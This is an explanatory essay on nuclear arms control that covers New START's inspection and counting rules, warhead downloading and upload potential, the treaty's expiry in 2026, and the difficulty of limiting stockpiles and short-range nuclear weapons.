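The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the procedure for the treaty's ten yearly base inspections. Under this procedure, the host learned which missile the inspectors would look at only when it was too late to change the number of warheads that missile carried.

The inspecting side announced its team's arrival at least 32 hours ahead, but the team usually named the base it would inspect only after landing, within four hours. The host then had one hour to freeze activity at the base, after which it could not open silo doors or submarine hatches, start work on reentry vehicles, or move missiles off the site. A country with extra warheads on its missiles could have removed them during the 32 hours, but it would have had to do so at every base the team might choose.

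The host had up to 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There, an escort gave the team a written list of the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The team picked one missile only after receiving this list. It could also pick one launcher that the host had declared empty and look inside.

For a missile in a silo, the inspectors could check the silo's position with a satellite receiver. They then watched the silo's upper edge continuously, normally from within 50 metres, and checked that vehicles approaching it held no reentry vehicles. The host usually removed the front section, the top part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles, and took it to a room the inspectors had already searched. The inspectors could watch or seal the exits while technicians prepared the front section out of their sight.

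The technicians could put a separate cover on each reentry vehicle and on other equipment, including the platform that held the reentry vehicles. The inspectors saw the covers beforehand and could measure the rigid ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away. They could count the covered objects and compare the number with the list, but they could not see the surface or exact shape of a reentry vehicle. Afterwards they searched the technicians' work areas to make sure that nobody had removed a reentry vehicle.

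If the host said one of the objects was a decoy, it could prove this with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The team first measured the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile and calculated a threshold from it. It then took two readings close to the object. If their average was no higher than the threshold, the object was not nuclear. The test gave a yes or no answer, so it revealed nothing about how a warhead was built.

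### Why checking one missile can deter cheating

Without the list, inspectors would have learned little about the total from one missile, since missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of reentry vehicles. But the host had already declared a number for every missile at the base, so the inspectors only had to test whether the list was true. Finding three reentry vehicles on a missile listed with two would have proved the declaration false.

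Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and secretly loads extra warheads on some of them. If inspectors pick missiles at random, the chance that one inspection finds an overloaded missile is the share of missiles that are overloaded. The chance of finding at least one in *n* inspections is

1 − (1 − share overloaded)ⁿ

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Extra warheads, at two each | Chance of discovery in 1 inspection | In 10 inspections (one year) | In 30 inspections (three years) |
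|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 80 | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 120 | 240 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A country could probably get away with adding eight extra warheads, but they would hardly matter beside a limit of 1,550. An attempt to add 240 would probably be caught within the year. A government can decide that a small gain is not worth the risk even if it is not sure it would be caught.

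The real odds were lower than in the table. Some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases, and inspectors could not reach submarines at sea. Neither side could inspect any one base more than twice a year, so a country could have concentrated its cheating at one base. If all 40 overloaded missiles were at a base with 150 missiles, two visits would have only a 46 percent chance of finding one. These odds assume random selection, but the inspecting side could use satellite images and other intelligence to choose where to go.

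Inspections could not have confirmed the total number of deployed warheads, even if none had found a discrepancy. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared its total, and inspectors never counted every deployed warhead. The inspections also did not cover warheads in storage. Covers over the mounting platform might have prevented an inspector from determining how many more reentry vehicles a missile had room for.

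### Separating the new rule from real cuts

The last START I totals, for July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States and almost 3,900 to Russia. The first New START totals, for 5 February 2011, were 1,800 for the United States and 1,537 for Russia, according to Inside Defense, a defence news service. On paper, the American force had shrunk by about 70 percent in 19 months and the Russian force by about 60 percent.

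Most of that change came from the new counting rule. A fair comparison needs the same definition at both dates, and the closest available definition counts the warheads on missiles plus the weapons available for bombers.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| START I count, July 2009 | over 5,900 | almost 3,900 |
| Estimated actual warheads, 2009 | about 2,200 | 2,600–2,700 |
| New START count, February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
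| Estimated actual warheads, 2011 | about 1,950 | about 2,400 |

For the United States, Kristensen subtracted 144 bombers from the 1,800, leaving 1,656 warheads on missiles, and estimated that bomber bases held up to 300 more weapons. The real reduction was therefore about 250 warheads, or 6 percent of the fall in the official count.

The Russian estimate is less certain. Kristensen estimated in 2010 that the bomber rule left out roughly 860 Russian weapons. Adding these to the official count of 1,537 gives a real reduction of 200 to 300 warheads, compared with an official reduction of more than 2,300. This assumes that Russia had a full load of weapons for its bombers. A similar assumption probably gave too high a total, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a website that tracks the Russian arsenal.

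START I's totals had also come to depend on how a country labeled its silos. In January 2009 the American count was 5,576, according to the official *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. By July it had risen by more than 300, although the United States was not expanding its force. The United States had 50 empty silos that had once held MX missiles. In January it declared them as Minuteman III silos, which counted as at most three warheads each, and in July as MX silos, which counted as ten. The relabeling alone added at least 350 warheads to the count, more than the whole increase.

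The number of American delivery vehicles fell from 1,198 in January 2009 to 882 in February 2011, also mostly because of the definitions. Of the 316 that dropped out of the count, 100 were silos that were already empty. Another 96 were tubes on four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles, and 48 were tubes on two submarines that were temporarily out of service. The remaining 72 were bombers.

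Russia's total of launchers and bombers fell from 811 to 521. An August 2009 post on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces gives the official figure of 811, and the site later published a calculation that only 608 of them could carry warheads. About 200 of the 290 that left the count were therefore already out of use.

The new count also let outsiders calculate the average number of warheads on each side's missiles, which the type rule had hidden. The average was 2.2 for the United States and 3.3 for Russia. Kristensen took this as nearly confirming a long-held suspicion that Russia loaded its missiles to capacity, while the United States left places empty.

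### Whether the treaty exaggerated its cuts

In April 2010 the State Department described the limit of 1,550 warheads as 74 percent below START I's limit and 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's, in *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*. The 74 percent figure means very little because it compares attributed warheads with actual ones.

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, attacked the second in *The "New START" Agreement* (2010). He pointed out that the Moscow Treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and that 1,550 was only 8.8 percent below the bottom of that range. He also gave an example in which the force grew. The United States had 60 nuclear bombers that could carry 1,136 weapons. With a single warhead on each of its 786 missiles, it could have had 1,922 warheads ready for use, more than the Moscow Treaty's lower figure, while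 counting as only 846 toward the limit of 1,550. The example ignored the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but even with 640 missiles, the most that limit allowed alongside the 60 bombers, the total would have been 1,776. Ford did not think this dangerous, and he cared more about openness between the two countries than about reductions. He objected to how the White House and the press described the treaty.

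Supporters replied that the cuts were still substantial. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) wrote that the limits would require each country to remove several hundred warheads. The 2011 figures only partly support this. The American count was 250 over the limit, but Russia's was already 13 below it, so Russia did not have to remove any. Russia's count then rose to 1,648 in September 2015, which was legal because the limits did not yet apply. The American count fell to 1,538 by the same date, and Kristensen put the number on missiles at about 1,450, some 200 fewer than in 2011. The treaty did reduce the number of warheads, but by much less than either official percentage implied.

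A better defence of the new rule is that it made the count of missile warheads follow the number actually deployed. Under START I, a country could cut its count by hundreds by filling in silos it no longer used, while taking half the warheads off its submarines could leave the count unchanged. New START's bomber count was still poor. Of the 144 American bombers that counted as deployed in 2011, only about 60 had nuclear missions, and the rest counted only because of their equipment.

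### Whether verification became weaker

Critics also objected that the new treaty weakened one of START I's checks and dropped another. The two sides had to share telemetry from no more than five missile tests a year, whereas START I had required them to share nearly all of it, and American monitors left the plant at Votkinsk, where Russia assembles its mobile missiles.

Pifer replied that the United States no longer needed telemetry to count warheads. Under START I, a missile's test record could determine the number attributed to its type, while New START inspectors could look at the missile itself. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to monitor the treaty. The Bush administration had already agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia now had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant, so that satellites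 could follow it, and each missile had its own identifier. Pifer also thought it ironic that some of these critics had supported the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification at all.

These replies are convincing for the limits New START set. The critics were right that the United States would learn less about how new Russian missiles performed, but the treaty did not limit performance.

Under New START, the public lost more information than the governments did. The two countries had published detailed data on their forces every six months under START I, but the first New START fact sheet had only six numbers, three for each country. The governments still exchanged the details privately, and each could publish its own data, but Russia did not. Kristensen warned that this secrecy could make it harder to bring other nuclear powers into arms control.

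### How the treaty ended

Both countries announced that they had met the limits by 5 February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for the five years it allowed. The two governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The lists and notifications continued until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

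The last totals that both sides declared are for 1 September 2022.

| | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

By September 2022 nobody had inspected a missile for two and a half years, so the only evidence for the Russian total, one warhead below the limit, was Russia's own declaration and whatever American intelligence could observe from outside. The United States later published its figures for 1 March 2023, which included 1,419 warheads, but Russia published none.

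New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without its inspections. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had reached a handshake agreement to stay within the limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, pointed out that without agreed definitions each government could decide for itself what counted. According to Lewis, Putin treats the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile, as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. New START had settled such questions with a range threshold of 5,500 kilometres and a list of missile types.

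When the six months were up, the newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned down Moscow's proposal to keep the limits and that the two governments were not holding talks. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The declaration set no limits and announced no arms control negotiations. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

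## Warheads removed but kept: downloading and upload potential

New START counted the reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, so a crew could lower the count by removing some and storing them. Arms control specialists call this downloading. In 2010 Pifer expected the United States to make its cuts mainly this way and, at least at first, to store many of the warheads it removed. A submarine with 20 missiles that carry eight warheads each counts as 160 warheads. If the Navy removes four from each missile, the submarine counts as 80. The 80 removed warheads still exist, and the missiles still have room for them.

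Downloading is cheaper than scrapping missiles, and it can also make a force safer from attack. Suppose a country may keep 400 warheads on land-based missiles that can each hold three. It could fully load 133 missiles and destroy the rest, or keep 400 missiles with one warhead each. With 400 missiles, an attacker has three times as many silos to hit and destroys only one warhead with each hit. But those missiles also have room for 800 more warheads, so the country could expand this force faster than one of 133 full missiles.

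### START I's downloading rules

START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, so removing warheads did not lower a side's count unless the treaty let it reduce that number. Article III allowed this only for existing types, and for no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists treats the American Minuteman III separately from other types.

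| | Minuteman III | Up to two other existing types |
|---|---|---|
| Most warheads a side could remove | 1,250, shared with the other types | 500, within the 1,250 |
| Most per missile | 2 | 4 |
| When the side had to destroy and replace the platform | Always | If it removed more than two warheads per missile |
| Where different loads could not mix | At the same ICBM base | At the same ICBM base, or at submarine bases on the same ocean |

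The platform is the part of the missile on which the reentry vehicles sit. If a crew takes two reentry vehicles off a three-place platform, it can put them back later. If the country destroys the platform and fits one with a single place, it must build and install another three-place platform before it can restore the warheads. Requiring a new platform made downloading slower and more expensive to reverse, but not permanent. A missile of another type that went from eight warheads to six could keep its old platform, so the treaty allowed a small amount of easy reversal.

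Taking all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the American allowance and left 250 for other types. The Soviet Union had already lowered the warhead number of its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven to three, and the treaty counted four warheads against the Soviet allowance for each of these missiles in service. According to a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists, this came to 896, which means 224 missiles and leaves 354 warheads for other types. Only deployed missiles counted, so Moscow would regain part of its allowance whenever it retired some.

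Two bans closed the remaining loopholes. Neither side could download heavy ICBMs, so the Soviet Union could not keep extra SS-18s by declaring that each carried fewer warheads. A new missile type could not carry more warheads than a type the same side had downloaded, with exceptions for the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18. Without the second ban, a country could have taken warheads off an old missile and used the room under the ceiling for a new one with a full load.

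### START II and land-based missiles

START I allowed each side 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs. START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in 1993, would have lowered that limit to 650 in its first phase and set a limit of 1,200 warheads on all ICBMs of types with more than one warhead. Its second phase would have reduced both numbers to zero. Submarine missiles could still have carried several warheads each, because submarines at sea are harder for an attacker to find than fixed silos.

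To make such deep cuts affordable, START II loosened the rules on downloading. It waived the ceilings of 1,250 and 500 and the requirement to replace platforms. It also let Russia reduce 105 SS-19s from six warheads each to one. Those missiles would have counted as 105 warheads but had room for 525 more. The treaty would have taken the most dangerous missiles out of daily service, but part of that change would have been easy to undo.

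START II never entered into force, and Russia renounced it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States later moved to single-warhead ICBMs anyway. Kristensen reports that the Air Force took the extra warheads off its last multiple-warhead Minuteman III in June 2014. New START did not require new warhead platforms, and he notes that the missiles could still carry more warheads. Russia kept several warheads on most of its ICBMs.

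### How many warheads each side could add

Upload potential is the number of stored warheads that a country could put back on its existing missiles and bombers. For each part of the force, it equals the number of empty warhead places or the number of stored warheads that fit them, whichever is smaller.

The best public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' annual surveys. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 1,930 warheads in storage (*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*) and that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). For each part of the force, the table subtracts deployed warheads from all available warheads, counting weapons at bomber bases as deployed.

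| | Deployed | Stored warheads it could add | Total after uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| US submarine missiles | 970 | 950 | 1,920 |
| US bombers | 300 | up to 580 | up to 880 |
| **US total** | **1,670** | **up to 1,930** | **up to 3,600** |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | 200 | 1,092 |
| Russian submarine missiles | 704 | 224 | 928 |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 386 | 586 |
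| **Russian total** | **1,796** | **810** | **2,606** |

The United States has 400 land-based Minuteman III missiles, each carrying one warhead. Those fitted for the W78, one of two US ICBM warhead types, could carry two or three. Adding two warheads to each of 200 missiles would use all 400 spare warheads.

The submarine-launched Trident II missile can carry eight warheads and usually carries four or five. The United States has said it will not deploy more than 240 of these missiles. Filling 240 missiles would add about 950 warheads, for a total of 1,920, which is also the survey's highest estimate of how many the Navy has. The last official count, for 2023, listed only 220 deployed missiles, and filling those would add about 790 warheads.

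The bomber figure, 580, is the least certain. It is what remains of the American reserve after subtracting the missile warheads, and it includes some short-range bombs that do not belong to the strategic force. Space on the aircraft is not the constraint, since in Ford's 2010 count 60 nuclear bombers could carry 1,136 weapons, far more than the number in storage.

Russia's extra submarine warheads would all go on one missile type, the Bulava, which can carry six warheads and which the survey assumes now carries four. Seven operational submarines carry 16 Bulavas each, so putting two more warheads on each of the 112 missiles would add 224. Russia's largest land-based missile, the SS-18, can carry ten warheads, and the survey estimates that Russia has reduced that load to meet the New START limit. If all 200 spare ICBM warheads came off the 40 remaining SS-18s, each now carries five.

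The United States could add about 1,350 warheads to its missiles, nearly doubling the 1,370 they carry now. Russia could add only 424 to its missiles, an increase of 27 percent. Almost half of Russia's upload potential consists of bomber weapons, which New START barely counted. The Russian survey also repeats a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, but the increase is 45 percent by its own 2026 numbers.

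Upload speed varies as much as upload capacity. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia would need hours or days to arm its bombers, months for its submarines, and several years for its ICBMs, because crews must reconfigure the ICBMs one at a time. The order is probably the same for the United States. Pifer wrote in 2010 that the United States could pass 3,000 deployed warheads within months. Its submarines can take on more warheads when they return to port, and an average patrol lasts 77 days. Land-based missiles would take longer, since at least some Minuteman IIIs would need new platforms, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

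These totals are upper limits and will probably fall. The United States plans to retire several hundred of its stored warheads before 2030. Its next missile submarines will have 16 tubes each, so a fleet of 12 would have room for 1,536 warheads at eight per missile. The Sentinel missile, which will replace the Minuteman III, might carry at most two warheads.

### Disabled tubes and converted bombers

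A country can also remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it can no longer use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's conversion rules as "far less demanding" than those of START I. The United States used them in two main ways.

The Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, 56 in all. The Air Force converted 41 B-52s to conventional weapons between September 2015 and March 2017, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. Thirty are still in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage, and one crashed. Small fins on the sides of the aircraft show which B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, so outside observers can sort them by tail number.

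Russia objected that the changes did not go far enough. When both governments declared in February 2018 that they had met the limits, the Russian foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. In September 2022 the American total of launchers and bombers was exactly at the limit of 800, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Adding back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have put it almost 100 over, so American compliance depended on whether the changes were sufficient.

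The State Department replied that the conversions complied with the treaty. Its legal case was strong, because the treaty required the tubes and bombers to be incapable of nuclear use and did not require the change to be permanent. But Russia was right that the United States could reverse the conversions. In August 2024 an official in the B-52 programme reportedly called restoring the bombers "relatively easy". Jeffrey Lewis, in his podcast with Aaron Stein, judged the change to the tubes "fairly reversible" and said it was hard to get information from the Navy about how it had been done.

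Reversing the conversions would do less than the number of tubes and aircraft suggests. The Navy has no more than about 1,920 submarine warheads, enough to fill 240 missiles, so reopening 56 tubes would let it spread those warheads over more missiles but would not add any. Thirty more nuclear B-52s could carry 600 cruise missiles, but the existing nuclear bombers already have more than enough room for the country's spare weapons. Reversing the conversions would matter more if the United States built new warheads. A reopened tube would be hard to detect from outside, but a restored B-52 would probably look different from a converted one.

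The Air Force also removed the missiles from 50 Minuteman silos to reach its planned 400. Congress required it to keep the empty silos "warm", meaning ready to hold missiles again. These silos still counted toward the limit of 800.

### Insurance or a weak limit

American officials call the stored warheads a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. The two risks call for different kinds of reserve.

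If engineers found a defect in one warhead design, the military would need to replace those warheads one for one with spares of another design, which would not require empty places. The Air Force estimated in 2020 that a three-year delay to the Sentinel could leave about 85 fewer ICBMs on alert, and Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon might compensate by putting more warheads on the remaining missiles. That would use empty places, but only about 85 of them if the aim were to keep the same number of warheads.

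Guarding against a treaty's collapse takes a much larger reserve. Pifer presented the stored warheads as a safeguard against Russian cheating, since the United States could respond within months. In 2023, the bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission, created by Congress, recommended preparing to deploy more warheads, including several on each ICBM, because the United States faces both Russia and China. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the Trump administration would be right to do so. Supporters of keeping a reserve can point out that New START ended without a replacement, and that a country that had destroyed its spare warheads would now have to build new ones.

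Critics answer that the same reserve weakens the limit. Kristensen called it a deficiency of New START that the treaty did not limit stored warheads or missiles that could carry several warheads. Russian planners have to consider the 1,350 warheads the United States could add to its missiles as well as the 1,370 already on them. If they respond with a larger reserve or new missiles, the treaty has limited what each side has ready but not the competition between them. In 2023, the State Department's International Security Advisory Board advised Washington to compete with Russia and China without speeding up an arms race.

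A limit on deployed warheads can still be valuable if reversing it takes time and the other side can see it happening. Uploading submarines would take months, and New START inspectors could have found a missile carrying more warheads than its owner had listed. Without inspections, that warning is mostly gone, so the warheads in reserve are more threatening now than when the treaty worked.

A treaty could keep part of the hedge by requiring single-place platforms, an approach based on START I's platform rule. A missile with such a platform can take a replacement for a faulty warhead but not two extra warheads, so the reserve would still insure against defects and an upload would be much slower. This would not satisfy those who want the reserve for the day a treaty ends, because they need to be able to upload quickly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely that day is, and whether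 a visible ability to upload makes it more or less likely.

### What has happened since February 2026

The United States has publicly left open the possibility of expanding its deployed nuclear forces. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected Russia's offer to keep to New START's central limits and called the treaty a "bad deal". An official American statement from February, quoted in *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, said that the country could use its stored weapons "if directed by the President". Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said it was ready to load more warheads onto Minuteman IIIs and make all B-52s nuclear-capable again if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Congress has authorised the B-52 work, which the administration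 would have to finish by the end of 2029 if it went ahead.

On 3 March the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two test reentry vehicles from California, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force Global Strike Command* page. The test showed that the missile can still release more than one reentry vehicle, but it does not show a decision to upload warheads. The Air Force has occasionally flown such tests for years, and it says it plans them long in advance and does not time them to outside events.

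The public record shows readiness to upload but nothing further. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) indicates that the Trump administration's nuclear strategy review was still pending in early August. On 28 October, Balzer was still arguing for uploading, which suggests that the administration had not yet announced it.

Russia has said that it intends to stay within the old limits, and Kristensen and colleagues thought in March that it appeared to be doing so. They estimated that Russian missiles carried 1,596 warheads, which is 46 above the limit of 1,550 before counting any bombers, but estimates of this kind are too uncertain for that difference to mean much. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times.

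Russia's more visible changes are to its missiles. On 12 May it announced a successful flight test of the Sarmat, which will replace the SS-18 and probably carry a similar load of up to ten warheads. It is also replacing the single-warhead Topol-M with the Yars, which carries up to three. According to the survey, this could add several hundred warheads, but Russia had only 78 Topol-Ms when it finished deploying them in 2012, so two extra warheads on each would add 156. The work is also slow. In December, Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, declared on duty the first Topol-M regiment due for conversion at Tatishchevo, a base in south-western Russia. Satellite images in February showed construction at only five of the regiment's silos.

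Satellites can track that kind of construction, but they cannot detect a change in the number of warheads inside a submarine's missiles. Two days after New START expired, Lewis said he would not be surprised if American submarines went back to sea carrying more warheads. If they have, the public cannot tell, and the Russian government probably cannot either.

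## Weapons with nothing visible to count: stockpiles and short-range arms

Since 1972, treaties that limited warheads have done so through the missiles and bombers that carry them. This approach does not cover warheads in storage, and no treaty has ever capped the number of warheads a country may own. It also works badly for short-range weapons, because the aircraft and missiles that deliver them often carry conventional explosives. In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a third START treaty should cover the destruction of strategic warheads as well as launchers. According to the Arms Control Association, the talks never began because they were to follow START II's entry into force, which never happened.

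Specialists call short-range nuclear weapons "non-strategic" or "tactical". The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* describes them as shorter-range systems with less powerful warheads, for possible use against troops or facilities on a battlefield. They have included mines, artillery shells, missiles and bombs. They received less attention in arms control, possibly because they did not directly threaten the continental United States.

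### Launchers that carry both kinds of warhead

Most of Russia's short-range launchers can fire either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the nuclear warheads normally stay in storage. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates the number of launchers and warheads in each force and also covers the DF-26, a Chinese intermediate-range missile.

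| Force | Launchers | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russian air, coastal and missile defence | 822 | 307 |
| Russian air force, without long-range bombers | 292 | 488 |
| Russian army | 188 | 232 |
| Chinese DF-26 missiles | 300 | 100 |

No single number of warheads attributed to each launcher would suit all of these weapons. Counting one warhead per launcher would nearly triple the figure for Russia's air and coastal defences and miss 40 percent of the warheads for its air force. A ceiling on launchers would also restrict conventional forces. At least 515 of the 822 air and coastal defence launchers have no nuclear warhead, but Russia would have to give up some of them to lower its count.

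The United States would face the same problem. Its 200 non-strategic weapons are all B61-12 bombs, which fighters such as the F-16 and F-35A can carry. The F-35A will eventually take over the nuclear role in the Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian air forces, so a limit on that aircraft would also restrict the conventional forces of four countries that own no nuclear weapons.

The alternative is to inspect the warheads themselves. Vaddi and Acton warned in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2020) that this would disrupt work at nuclear bases in Russia, the United States and some NATO countries. They thought an acceptable system would take years to design. Russia also has a political reason to refuse. It describes its short-range weapons as an offset to the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO, according to the Congressional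 Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

### How large the stockpiles are

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 separate usable warheads from retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| | Strategic | Non-strategic | Total usable | Non-strategic share | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,500 | 200 | 3,700 | 5% | 1,342 |
| Russia | 2,606 | 1,794 | 4,400 | 41% | 1,020 |
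| China | not separated | not separated | 620 | not estimated | none listed |

The 100 Chinese warheads for the DF-26 would make up 16 percent of China's total if one classed them as non-strategic.

The Russian numbers are uncertain. In March, Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, with up to 2,000 warheads for short-range use. Kristensen and Korda think the total is closer to 4,400. Their estimate rose by 91 in a year, largely because they reassessed how many warheads Russia assigns to short-range weapons.

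Russia has nine times as many non-strategic warheads as the United States, but its total stockpile is only about a fifth larger because the United States has about 900 more strategic warheads, including those in reserve. Russia would therefore make nearly all the cuts under a limit on short-range weapons alone. A single ceiling on all warheads would divide the cuts much more evenly, and each side could choose its own mix of strategic and non-strategic weapons.

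### The pledges of 1991

The largest cuts in short-range weapons came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ballistic missiles. It would also take non-strategic warheads off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges that also covered nuclear landmines. Bush and Yeltsin went further the following January. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States acted on its own and challenged Moscow to do the same.

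The Arms Control Association estimates that the initiatives cut deployed weapons by 5,000 on the American side and 13,000 on the Russian side. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a total of perhaps 17,000 withdrawn from service. START I took about a decade from Reagan's first proposal to signature. The presidents could move faster with the initiatives because they did not need to agree on definitions or inspections.

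The pledges were not legally binding, and neither side could verify them. The Arms Control Association says significant questions remain about how fully Russia carried out its part. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) concludes that unilateral steps are quick and flexible and can help restart stalled talks, but usually lack cooperative monitoring. Circumstances in 1991 were also unusually favorable, because the Soviet Union was dissolving and Bush wanted to reduce the risk that its weapons would spread. Without verification, a government that wanted to keep its short-range weapons could make the same pledge and ignore it.

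### Banning a class of missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. After that, neither needed to count the other's missiles or find out what warheads they carried, because a single missile of the banned class was a violation.

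A ban works only if outsiders can recognise the weapons it covers. The INF Treaty defined its class by range and by launch from the ground, and neither is obvious from a missile's appearance. A Tomahawk cruise missile was legal on a ship but would have been illegal on a truck. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a banned range. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles and that armed drones were equivalent to banned missiles.

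The United States left the treaty in August 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*, Washington believed by late 2020 that Russia had deployed about 100 of the disputed missiles. Meanwhile, the US Army had chosen variants of two Navy missiles, including the Tomahawk, for its own land-based launcher. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered mutual inspections at NATO missile-defence sites and Russian bases in Kaliningrad, but the Trump administration dismissed the offer.

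The treaty lasted 31 years, longer than any of the agreements that set ceilings on strategic missiles. But even a small dispute is serious under a ban, because ten missiles of a forbidden kind call the whole agreement into question, while ten missiles over a ceiling of 700 would hardly matter.

### The Senate's demand and the freeze of 2020

When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, its *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) required the president to certify that the United States would seek talks with Russia on short-range, or tactical, weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The talks were to address the "disparity" between the two countries' stockpiles and reduce these weapons verifiably. The president also had to report every year on why no agreement existed.

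The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all failed to get an agreement on Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The United States had only a couple of hundred such weapons to trade. The Senate had also ruled out including missile defences in the talks, which were among the subjects Russia wanted to discuss in 2021.

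The complaint has continued since the treaty ended. In February Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang reported. DiNanno (2026) told senators in March that the old argument that New START would lead to limits on tactical weapons "did not hold up well". A Senate committee has since recommended authorising new air-launched and ground-launched tactical weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). If the United States builds them, it will have more to trade in negotiations, but they will also add to the weapons that any treaty has to count.

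The Trump administration proposed a wider limit in October 2020, four months before New START was due to expire. It offered to extend the treaty for a year if both countries froze their total number of warheads, of every type, for that year. Russia agreed to a freeze on condition that the United States made no "additional demands", according to a Russian statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. This condition ruled out definitions, declarations, exchanges of data and verification.

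Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, said that the two countries were on the brink of a deal. *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) quotes him as saying in December that they only had to define what they were freezing, set the cap and start talks on verification. But those three steps covered most of the hard questions in any limit on warheads.

The size of a warhead stockpile depends on whether retired warheads count. By the 2026 estimates, the United States has 3,700 warheads excluding retired ones and 5,042 including them. Kristensen and Korda think it may also keep 340 warheads in long-term storage, outside the official stockpile, to use in making a new type. It also stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores at a plant in Texas. A country could freeze its warheads and still keep the parts for thousands more.

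Verification was the other obstacle. Washington wanted portal monitoring, which stations inspectors outside the plants that build and dismantle warheads. By recording every warhead that entered or left, inspectors could detect growth without knowing the size of the stockpile, so a freeze is in one respect easier to check than a ceiling. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, recalled the American inspectors stationed outside Russian military plants in the 1990s and said, "There is no coming back to this system."

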